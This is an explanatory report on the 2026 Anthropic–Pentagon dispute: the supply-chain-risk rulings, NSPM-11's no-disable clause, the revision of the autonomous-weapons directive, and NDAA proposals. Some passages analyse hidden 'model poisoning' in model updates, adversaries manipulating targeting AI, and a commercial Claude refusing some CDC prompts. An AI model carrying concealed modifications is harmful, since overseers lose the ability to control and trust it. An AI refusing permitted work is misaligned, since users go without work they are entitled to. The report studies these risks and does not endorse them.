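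In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, an objection that better models could remove. On surveillance, the company argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law "was not written to address", an objection that only a change in the law would remove.

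Two episodes made the Pentagon more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to either limit. Anthropic denies wanting to approve operations. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's head of policy said under oath that the company had offered a clause disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

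Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use of Claude, and Lin noted that Michael had identified no step Anthropic took to stop it.

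On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies to supply what national defense needs. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company.

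Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, but they define supply-chain risk differently.

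| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, by 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
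| Effect | Designation set aside | Designation in force |

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, and does not apply to a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing the government, and had failed to give the company a hearing beforehand. The Pentagon conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. She ruled that eight civilian agencies had also acted unlawfully when they cut the company off on Trump's orders.

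The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) took a broader view of section 4713, under which the company's good intentions did not matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon therefore "reasonably feared" that the company might alter Claude to block national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

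According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate", which is listed with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The majority is right that "any person" is broader than "an adversary", but that phrase defines who can pose a risk, not whether an honest contract restriction is the kind of conduct Congress meant.

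The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. Lin found that the refusal alone would not have led to the penalties. The government had told her that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract said, and she took this as a concession that signing would not have prevented the penalties. If the D.C. Circuit is right, other suppliers can avoid a designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms, but if Lin is right, they may also have to avoid criticizing the department in public.

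On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. There appears to be no public record of a decision as of early December.

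Until then, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. Contractors may still use Claude for other customers, though some could stop doing so. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

### Four cases under the no-disable clause

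Both courts reviewed decisions made before June, so neither ruling settles what NSPM-11 means. Breaking Defense reported that the memo orders agencies to end contracts with any company that "tries to restrict" the government's use of its AI. The White House text is narrower. Its no-disable clause targets a company's "capability" to "prevent use of" a system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is debatable whether that includes a written limit on use.

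| What the company has or does | Does the no-disable clause prohibit it? |
|---|---|
| Keeps a remote shut-off | Yes, though systems in a company's own data center raise a further problem |
| Changes the model without telling the government | Yes, if the change is material |
| Limits use by contract, with no technical means of enforcement | Ambiguous |
| Trains the model to refuse some requests | Ambiguous |

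The clause most clearly covers a remote shut-off, because it prohibits having the power as well as using it. But the evidence in California was that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" Claude on military systems once it had delivered the model. In a declaration on March 17, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. On this point, then, the June memo guards against what future suppliers might do more than against anything Anthropic was able to do.

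Even this case is harder with cloud computing, because a company that runs a model in its own data center can always stop running it. Read literally, the clause would require agencies to keep working copies on hardware they control. Officials might instead accept backup arrangements and a contractual promise, but the company would still be able to shut the model off.

An unannounced update also falls within the clause if it materially changes the system. Anthropic could not make such a change to Claude overnight, because it cannot patch a model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. The Pentagon and cloud providers test the replacement before anyone uses it on a mission, and the Pentagon decides when to install it.

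The remaining risk is that a new version contains a hidden change that the tests miss. Government lawyers called this "model poisoning". If Anthropic concealed such a change, officials would have approved the new version without knowing about the change, and the clause requires both knowledge and approval. It is less clear how the clause applies to an accidental side effect of training that the company itself had not noticed. The D.C. Circuit took the danger seriously because the military has to keep replacing its models and cannot use ones "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. Lin answered that many other suppliers could do the same, so the danger did not justify singling out Anthropic.

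The clause does not resolve the most important case, the contractual usage policy. Lin described Anthropic's policy for the military as "a purely contractual limit". The company could not enforce it technically or see the military's prompts to check for violations. On a narrow reading of the clause, a company with only a contractual limit has no capability to prevent anything. The other verbs in the clause support this reading, since disabling, degrading or modifying a system means acting on the system itself.

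A broader reading is also reasonable. "Prevent use of" should cover something that "disable" does not, and that may be a legal right to withdraw a license. Michael had made a similar argument under section 3252, claiming that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto". Lin rejected that interpretation of the statute, but the memo uses different words.

Trump could have settled the matter by repeating the "any lawful use" rule from Hegseth's January 9 strategy. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the strategy as also calling for models "free from usage policy constraints". The memo contains neither phrase, which favors the narrow reading, though the drafters may have thought the January rule was enough. Which reading is right matters little for Pentagon contracts, because officials must ask for "any lawful use" anyway. It matters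 more at agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA, because Hegseth's strategy does not bind them.

A model trained to refuse some requests is ambiguous for another reason. The company does nothing after delivery, but the refusals may still prevent the user from completing a task. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. If the government knows about the refusals when it buys the model, it has arguably just chosen a tool with limits, but a commander who first encounters them during a mission could fairly say that the company has degraded the system.

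A model's refusals may conflict more directly with the memo's requirement that AI be steerable. But the memo also requires AI systems to operate lawfully, and a model that declined to track Americans illegally would help meet that requirement. A rule against every refusal would remove safeguards that few officials would want to lose. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic had blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

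### When agencies must end a contract

A company that breaks the no-disable clause once does not automatically lose its contracts. The termination order applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memo's four pillars. A pattern already implies repetition, so the word "repeatedly" suggests the standard is hard to meet. One refusal in one negotiation should not meet it, but insisting on the same two limits with every agency for several years might.

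The order is also weak because the pillars mostly tell agencies what to do. A company cannot itself disobey an instruction that agencies "shall accelerate AI adoption". An official who wanted to end a contract over a usage policy would have to argue that the policy kept the agency from meeting its own duties. The adoption pillar, which calls for making the most advanced models "broadly available", gives that argument some support even if the no-disable clause does not apply.

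Once an agency finds a pattern, the order can extend beyond the contract in which the trouble arose, so a company could lose work translating documents because of its position on weapons. The order must still comply with the law. Lin's ruling allows the government to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, but not as punishment for what the company says in public.

### The arguments over company limits

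One argument for the government is that a commander cannot plan an operation around a tool that its seller may withdraw. Trump writes in the memo that troops need "full confidence" that their AI will be available when it matters most. Thayer (2026) makes the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of technology a mission depends on.

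This concern applies even if the supplier never interferes. An officer who has to ask whether a use breaks the contract may hesitate or call a lawyer, and Anthropic's two categories have unclear boundaries. For example, a missile defense system that fires faster than a person can react might count as lethal autonomous warfare. Another argument is that company limits are undemocratic, because voters can remove a president who uses AI badly but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

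These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to call the company a security risk. Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit in May that the government could just not buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government replied that even if it didn't buy Claude directly, other contractors' products would still contain it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine each contractor's use of Claude.

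On the other side, Horowitz asks how the country benefits if it is "deprived of the talent and technology" of a leading AI company. The government's conduct suggests that officials recognized this loss. Anthropic gave agencies access to its Mythos model for cyber defense, and news reports in April indicated that the NSA had begun to deploy it. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic was a saboteur. The loss could also grow if other companies decide that military work is too risky. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation.

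Defenders of company limits also see them as a stopgap until Congress fills the gaps in the law that Warren pointed out in her July letters. A company's limit can take effect as soon as both sides sign, while passing a law may take years.

The stopgap is weak, however. It binds only the company's own customers, and the Pentagon can turn to a rival that does not ask for such limits, as it did. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, which undermines the claim that it had a veto but also weakens the protection. Its ban on mass surveillance depended on the Pentagon reporting its own violations or on someone leaking them. At most, the limit gave officials inside the department a written promise to point to when they objected to a plan.

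Nguyen asks whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should have the authority to set these limits. The courts have answered only part of this question. Both accept that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and refuse terms it dislikes, but neither decided whether AI should ever select human targets or analyze Americans' data in bulk. The D.C. Circuit left it to the secretary to balance the risks from new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In practice, then, the executive branch sets the limits unless Congress does, and a company's main power is to decline to sell.

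### What the memo was meant to achieve, and what followed

Three specialists who spoke to Breaking Defense in June disagreed about how the memo would affect this dispute. Shanahan thought it came too late to influence the lawsuits but could give the administration a "do-over". If the administration lost in court, it could cite the memo and try again to cancel Anthropic's contracts. Tillipman thought that was unlikely to succeed legally. She "never read this as a litigation hedge" and thought the administration wanted a stronger position in its next dispute, whichever company that involved. Mulchandani saw the affair as "a contract issue that got out of hand" and expected the wording of each contract to matter more than the memo.

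There has since been little chance to test Shanahan's theory. The administration lost in California but won in the D.C. Circuit, so the Pentagon can already exclude Claude without the memo. A defeat before the full court could make a second attempt attractive, but officials could then use their ordinary power to end contracts for convenience, which does not require a pattern of conduct. That makes Tillipman's account more persuasive. The memo specifies what every national security agency is to demand from its suppliers, which designating a single company could not do.

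Tillipman also said she was waiting to see what the policy "looks like in a clause", and Mulchandani's argument also depends on how contracts word it. It is unclear whether agencies have since written a standard clause, ended any contract under the memo or granted a waiver. They were due to revise their procurement processes by October 3, but the memo did not require them to publish the results or announce waivers.

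The NSA's use of Mythos is the most likely case for a waiver, but that use reportedly began about two months before Trump signed the memo, so it does not prove that anyone has granted one. If someone has, the one-year limit on waivers would require the NSA to decide during 2027 whether to seek another or stop using the model.

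## The rewrite of the rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had a policy on lethal autonomous warfare, one of the two uses Anthropic wanted to rule out, since it issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote a letter in response, the most direct reaction to the memo from any member of Congress. How much an update could take away depends on what the existing version requires, which is less than officials and journalists often suggest.

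### What the 2023 version requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the latest public version of the directive, took effect on January 25, 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous if it can attack without the operator's input. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the target or a specific group of targets. The weapon may then track them, decide when to fire and home in by itself.

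Engineers must design both kinds so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Noah Tan notes in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 24, 2026) that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. A commander could exercise judgment by approving every shot, or by choosing a stretch of sea and a two-hour period in which only enemy warships should be present and letting the weapon find and attack them. The directive allows the second method, but the weapon must stay within the commander's limits, and must break off or request more operator input if it cannot.

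The military must test these weapons in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. Changes made after the first operational tests require further testing to make sure critical safety features still work. The directive gives much of the job of setting test standards and judging results to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Hegseth cut by more than half in 2025.

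The directive allows some risk of unintended attacks. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing such attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never attacking.

Autonomous weapons that are not exempt also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, holds the research post, so he has a say in which autonomous weapons the Pentagon develops.

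In the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within a set time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. In the second, they check the testing, the operators' training and the procedures for switching the weapon off. Lawyers review the weapon before each decision.

| Type of weapon | What the operator does | Senior review |
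|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or a specific group of targets | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can stop an attack | Not required when the weapon defends bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or mass attacks, or defends deployed drones, and attacks only equipment; otherwise required |
| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon | Required, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment |

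The exemptions for defensive weapons exist because some attacks, such as thirty missiles fired at a ship at once, leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. An approved weapon does not need to be reviewed again unless its algorithms, targets, mission or surroundings change substantially. "In cases of urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The directive does not define an urgent need or set a time limit for the waiver.

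None of this bans autonomous weapons. Horowitz, whom the Pentagon had assigned to revise the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but sets requirements. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for international limits on such weapons, agreed that the revision did not radically change the 2012 policy and therefore called it "an inadequate response" to the ethical and legal risks.

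The directive also covers only weapons, and it excludes cyber tools, mines and unarmed drones. NOTUS reported that it does not cover testing protocols for AI, but that claim is too broad, since the directive requires "rigorous" testing of AI inside a weapon. However, a chatbot that suggests targets to a planning staff, as Claude reportedly did in the Iran campaign, would normally fall outside the directive.

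### "Always in the loop"

In June 2026 a Defense Department official gave NOTUS a more reassuring account, saying that the military's policies include "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official also cited Directive 3000.09 to support the claim that an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous systems.

The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop", and its rules do not require a human to approve each strike. In most discussions of these weapons, as Tan explains, a human in the loop chooses or approves the target, which roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category. A human "on the loop" only supervises the weapon and can intervene. The directive permits weapons that have a human only on the loop, in some cases without senior review, and sets out how officials may approve weapons with no human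 supervision.

The official could have meant only that a person always decides to activate the weapon and sets the limits of its mission. The directive makes that person responsible for the result, since it requires anyone who authorizes or operates such a weapon to follow the law of war. That would be a much weaker assurance than most people would take from the statement. The words "critical operational decisions" weaken it further, because the department determines which decisions are critical.

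The statement may still be accurate about current practice. Tan knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but he also knew of no direct Pentagon statement that it had not. He reads the directive as showing that the military does not currently authorize such weapons, but the text shows only that they need approval, not whether anyone has given it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review, so outsiders cannot easily check.

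Practice can be stricter than the policy. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone from the defense company Anduril that can find and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to attack. A human is in the loop because of the drone's design and operating procedures, and the directive would allow officials to approve a version without that step. If the Pentagon intends to keep a human in every such decision, it could say so in the new directive.

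### Gallego's letter

Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth on June 12, a week after Trump signed the memo. Unlike Warren in her letters, Gallego (2026) named NSPM-11 and cited specific sections. He worried about a revision that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

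The memo calls for removing "unnecessary barriers" to deployment and for adapting commercial or open-source AI, and it gives the Pentagon 90 days to update the rules. Gallego doubted that this was enough time for officials to properly analyze the risks of any changes. He argued that if they weakened the safeguards, autonomous weapons could kill American or allied troops, or civilians in the countries that host them. A host government might respond by restricting American access to its bases or airspace, which would give adversaries a reason to cause such an incident on purpose by manipulating weapons fielded too quickly.

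The last and most original step in Gallego's argument is that an adversary unable to destroy an American base might instead try to get the United States expelled from it. For example, it could learn which shapes or signals a drone's software mistakes for a missile launcher and reproduce them near a busy road. Open-source AI could make this easier because the adversary can study its own copy of the model, though Gallego does not spell out that connection. The 2023 directive addresses the danger by requiring tests against adaptive adversaries and protection against tampering, so losing those provisions would do the most to prove him right.

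Gallego's first step is less well supported, because the memo does not instruct the Pentagon to loosen the directive. A press release from his office says Trump ordered the update to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026), but those words come from the memo's adoption pillar, not from the order on the directive. Still, the new version must fit all four pillars, including adoption, so Gallego had some basis for expecting pressure toward speed. But the assurance pillar requires rigorous testing, which creates pressure in the opposite direction.

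He asked Hegseth to answer six questions by June 26:

1. How would the updated directive prevent friendly fire against US troops, whether from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or AI that recommends targets?
2. Had the department assessed whether adversaries wanted to use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to allied territory? If so, could he see the assessment?
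3. How was it balancing rapid adoption against the danger of manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths?
4. What safeguards protected civilians in host nations?
5. Had allies been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory or passing through it, and how often?
6. Who was responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm, and did the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon unit, have staff dedicated to it?

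Only the first of these questions is about what the new directive would contain. None is directly about whether it would keep the words "appropriate levels of human judgment", although the letter's opening mentions the subject. The questions about targeting recommendations go beyond the scope of the 2023 version, which does not cover software that only gives advice. To answer them fully, Hegseth would have had to explain whether he planned to extend the directive or govern that software in some other way.

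Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision to kill makes killing easier, and so makes it "easier for you to go to war". That objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. It is broader than his argument in the letter, where he raised only harms that a defense secretary would want to avoid for military reasons.

Gallego had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week, but his deadline had not yet passed. There appears to be no public record of a later reply, though Hegseth may have answered privately.

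### A routine update or an overhaul

Horowitz was calmer about the rewrite. He told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had already announced an update before the memo, and that "it makes sense for policy to adapt as the technology changes". The Arms Control Association similarly traces the prospect of change to Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use", which implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The memo therefore added a deadline and a yearly review to a process that had already begun. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle.

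Horowitz also told NOTUS that he was not especially concerned about the possible changes, because he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. This is consistent with his distrust of the White House. A president may see legal limits as an obstacle, but the armed forces have their own reason to keep testing weapons whatever the directive requires, because no commander wants a drone that might attack friendly troops.

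Of the dangers that worried Gallego, that incentive works best against friendly fire, because the unit using the weapon suffers from its faults. It is weaker against civilian deaths and lost basing rights, where the harm falls on other people or comes later. Commanders who want reliable weapons can also still accept poorly tested ones in the middle of a war. The auditors' finding in 2026 that weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" suggests that the military's interest in reliability is not always enough. Horowitz did not rely entirely on that incentive, and thought Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions about force into law.

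Shanahan told Breaking Defense that 90 days was tight but "entirely doable" for modest changes, in the outlet's paraphrase, and that a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly in that time. He also said that some changes were due. The current version came out only two months after ChatGPT, so its drafters could not have planned for the AI systems that followed. He expected technology companies to wait with "fingers crossed" and to be relieved if the revision was reasonable.

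The history of the 2023 version supports Gallego. That revision took at least eight months, from May 2022, when Breaking Defense reported the first details, to January 2023, when the Pentagon finished it. According to Human Rights Watch, it was not a radical change. A much larger rewrite in less than half the time would have left little room for the kind of analysis he wanted.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

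Tan wanted the Pentagon to update the rules, not overhaul them, and to sharpen its definitions in the process. People use "autonomous weapon" for very different things, which makes it hard for companies, lawmakers and commanders to know what they are agreeing to. The definitions also affect which weapons need senior review, because those the Pentagon classifies as semi-autonomous do not.

The classification depends partly on intention. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. A drone that could choose its own targets may qualify as semi-autonomous if the military intends to use it only with an operator's approval. To prevent abuse, the directive forbids commanders to use or modify such a weapon in an autonomous way without a new approval. But the difference between the two categories might be only a software setting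 and a line in a manual, which is harder for an outsider to inspect than a difference in hardware.

Tan's main example concerns the term "specific target group". An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than each tank. In the example, reconnaissance aircraft spot a formation, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan asks whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

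If the drones may still attack after the group of tanks breaks up, the software has to decide which tanks are the right targets, and the commander's original choice no longer determines what is attacked. It is unclear whether the commander who approved the strike would be responsible if the drones then hit something unlawfully. But if the drones have to stop when the group breaks up, an enemy could defeat the weapon just by dispersing. The directive does not resolve this. A new version could do so by stating how long a selection lasts or what must happen when the group breaks up.

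The existing directive's glossary expressly states that a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, does not qualify as a specific target group. An operator therefore cannot turn an autonomous weapon into a semi-autonomous one by telling it to attack all tanks. Tan is more tentative, writing that the directive's examples "could suggest" that broad categories such as "any armored vehicle" are too general.

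Tan also thinks the definitions may locate autonomy in the wrong place. The company Scale AI promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents analyze incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. Each missile in such an operation could be semi-autonomous, with a human approving every target, even though AI had found and ranked the targets and written the plan. CSIS would go further and treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system.

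That approach would bring the software behind the Iran strikes much closer to the directive's rules and would address Gallego's concern about targeting recommendations. But if every planning tool used in targeting needed two rounds of approval by three senior officials, the reviews could become slow or perfunctory. Separate testing rules for such tools might work better than broadening the definition of a weapon, though the Pentagon would then need to decide how thoroughly humans must check an AI's recommendations.

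### Whether the new version came out

The update was due on September 3, 2026. The Pentagon was still revising the directive and had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which draws on Washington Post reporting. As of early December, there appears to be no public record of a new version. Officials may have finished one without releasing it, since the memo doesn't require publication, but the 2023 version was public, so a secret replacement would be a notable change. If nobody has signed a new version, the 2023 rules remain in force.

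Some web pages suggest that the update has already been made. In June, months before the deadline, Tech Jacks Solutions described it as "independently confirmed as having occurred", but warned that its sources might be referring to an earlier update, as they very probably were. The 2023 version can be recognized by its date, January 25, 2023, and the name of Kathleen Hicks, Biden's deputy secretary of defense. Any update made in response to NSPM-11 would have to be dated after June 5, 2026.

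Without a new text, nobody outside the government can say what changed, so critics have had to judge the Pentagon by its other decisions. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the rejection of Anthropic's limits "a clear sign" that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

Talks in Geneva in early September gave more evidence of the administration's preferences. Governments were negotiating a non-binding UN text on lethal autonomous weapons that could become the basis for a treaty. IANS reports that US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the final day and forced out several safeguards. The US team included Pentagon representatives, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Much of the deleted language resembles the Pentagon's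 own policy.

| Removed from the UN text | Counterpart in the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Weapons must operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way | Weapons must "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions; reliability is one of the Pentagon's AI principles |
| Users must take ethical considerations into account | Use of AI in weapons must be consistent with the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles |
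| References to explainability and traceability | Technology must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" |
| Humans must review targets that AI identifies before an attack | None |

Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned that the weaker text could let machines "make life-and-death decisions without human control". The final document still says that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. A government may also oppose an international rule that it follows at home, because it does not want other countries to interpret the rule or hold it to account. So the deletions do not prove that the Pentagon will drop the same language from its directive. The last row is the most informative about the new version, because the United States rejected abroad a requirement that its own official had, in effect, described as existing policy.

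While the rules remained unpublished, the Pentagon reorganized to field more drones. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to the department's leadership. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. A November 30 memo sets deadlines of January 7, 2027 for a nominee to lead the command and October 1, 2027 for a first working capability, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

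The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Many of these systems will be unarmed or semi-autonomous and will not need senior review. But if the command also fields many new kinds of autonomous weapons, the same few officials will have to review each one twice. They will then face more pressure to shorten the reviews, use the waiver or widen the exemptions, any of which a new directive could do openly.

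## What Congress was urged to put into law, and what it wrote

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy. Congress treats it as must-pass, so members attach measures that might fail on their own. In 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee used it to try, for the first time, to regulate autonomous weapons and military AI by statute. Unlike NSPM-11 or Directive 3000.09, a rule in the NDAA stays in force until another law changes it.

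### What the experts asked for

Nguyen wanted Congress to write the memo's main elements into the coming defense and intelligence bills: the revised rules on autonomous weapons "once issued", the assurance and accountability mechanisms, the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and money for skilled staff, computing and independent evaluation. Nguyen thought that the executive should not decide alone what counts as unlawful surveillance, and that a statute would turn the memo's "posture into a clear, credible commitment".

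Two of these requests are harder to meet than they look. If Congress copied the memo's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, the statute would forbid only what the law already forbids. To add a new restriction, Congress would have to name specific practices, such as searching purchased location records without a warrant. The Pentagon has published no revised weapons rules, so Congress can only work from the 2023 version or promise to adopt a text that most members have not seen.

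Horowitz asked for less, telling NOTUS that Congress could make a difference with a law that "enshrines the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force. He did not say whether a person must approve each target or may set the limits of an attack and let the weapon select targets within them. In his assessment of the memo, he also urged Congress to keep watching military AI through this year's NDAA, because holding humans accountable works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks.

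Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had welcomed the memo, made the most specific request. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent to both armed services committees in June, the group objected that the directive never defines its "levels of human judgment" and that the Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress. The group wanted the law to require a human operator to approve each target, with enough time and information to exercise real judgment.

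The condition about time and information matters because a person can approve a target without thinking about it. Just Security warned Congress that operators tend to defer to a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, and that they lose their own skills as they rely on the machine. A law that required only a person's approval could therefore do little to make civilians safer.

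On October 22, when the bills were largely written, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published Allison McManus's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. It called for "robust guardrails" so that the Pentagon would protect safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops AI. The House had passed its bill three months earlier, so the paper could affect only the negotiations over the final text.

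The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reviewed both bills on September 18 and found notable progress on six of its eight priorities. None of the eight concerns AI, so the review doesn't show that Congress had met the requests above. But two of the priorities relate to the memo's reliance on the chain of command. POGO wanted the Pentagon to justify firing generals, and a clearer process for handling orders that may be unlawful. An officer told to use AI for unlawful surveillance would need both protections.

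### Which texts came before the memo

The House Armed Services Committee finished its bill the day before Trump signed the memo, so it cannot have written the text in response to the published memo. The committee's leaders released their drafts on May 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill 44–12 late on June 4, after a 14-hour session on about 900 amendments.

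On June 8, three days after the signing, Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced a bill on autonomous weapons and military AI. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons holds the same position on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon. The Armed Services Committee approved its NDAA 18–9 two days later, after meeting in closed session. The Arms Control Association reports that the NDAA's AI provisions largely track the Coons-Reed bill and that the Republican majority accepted them into the base text.

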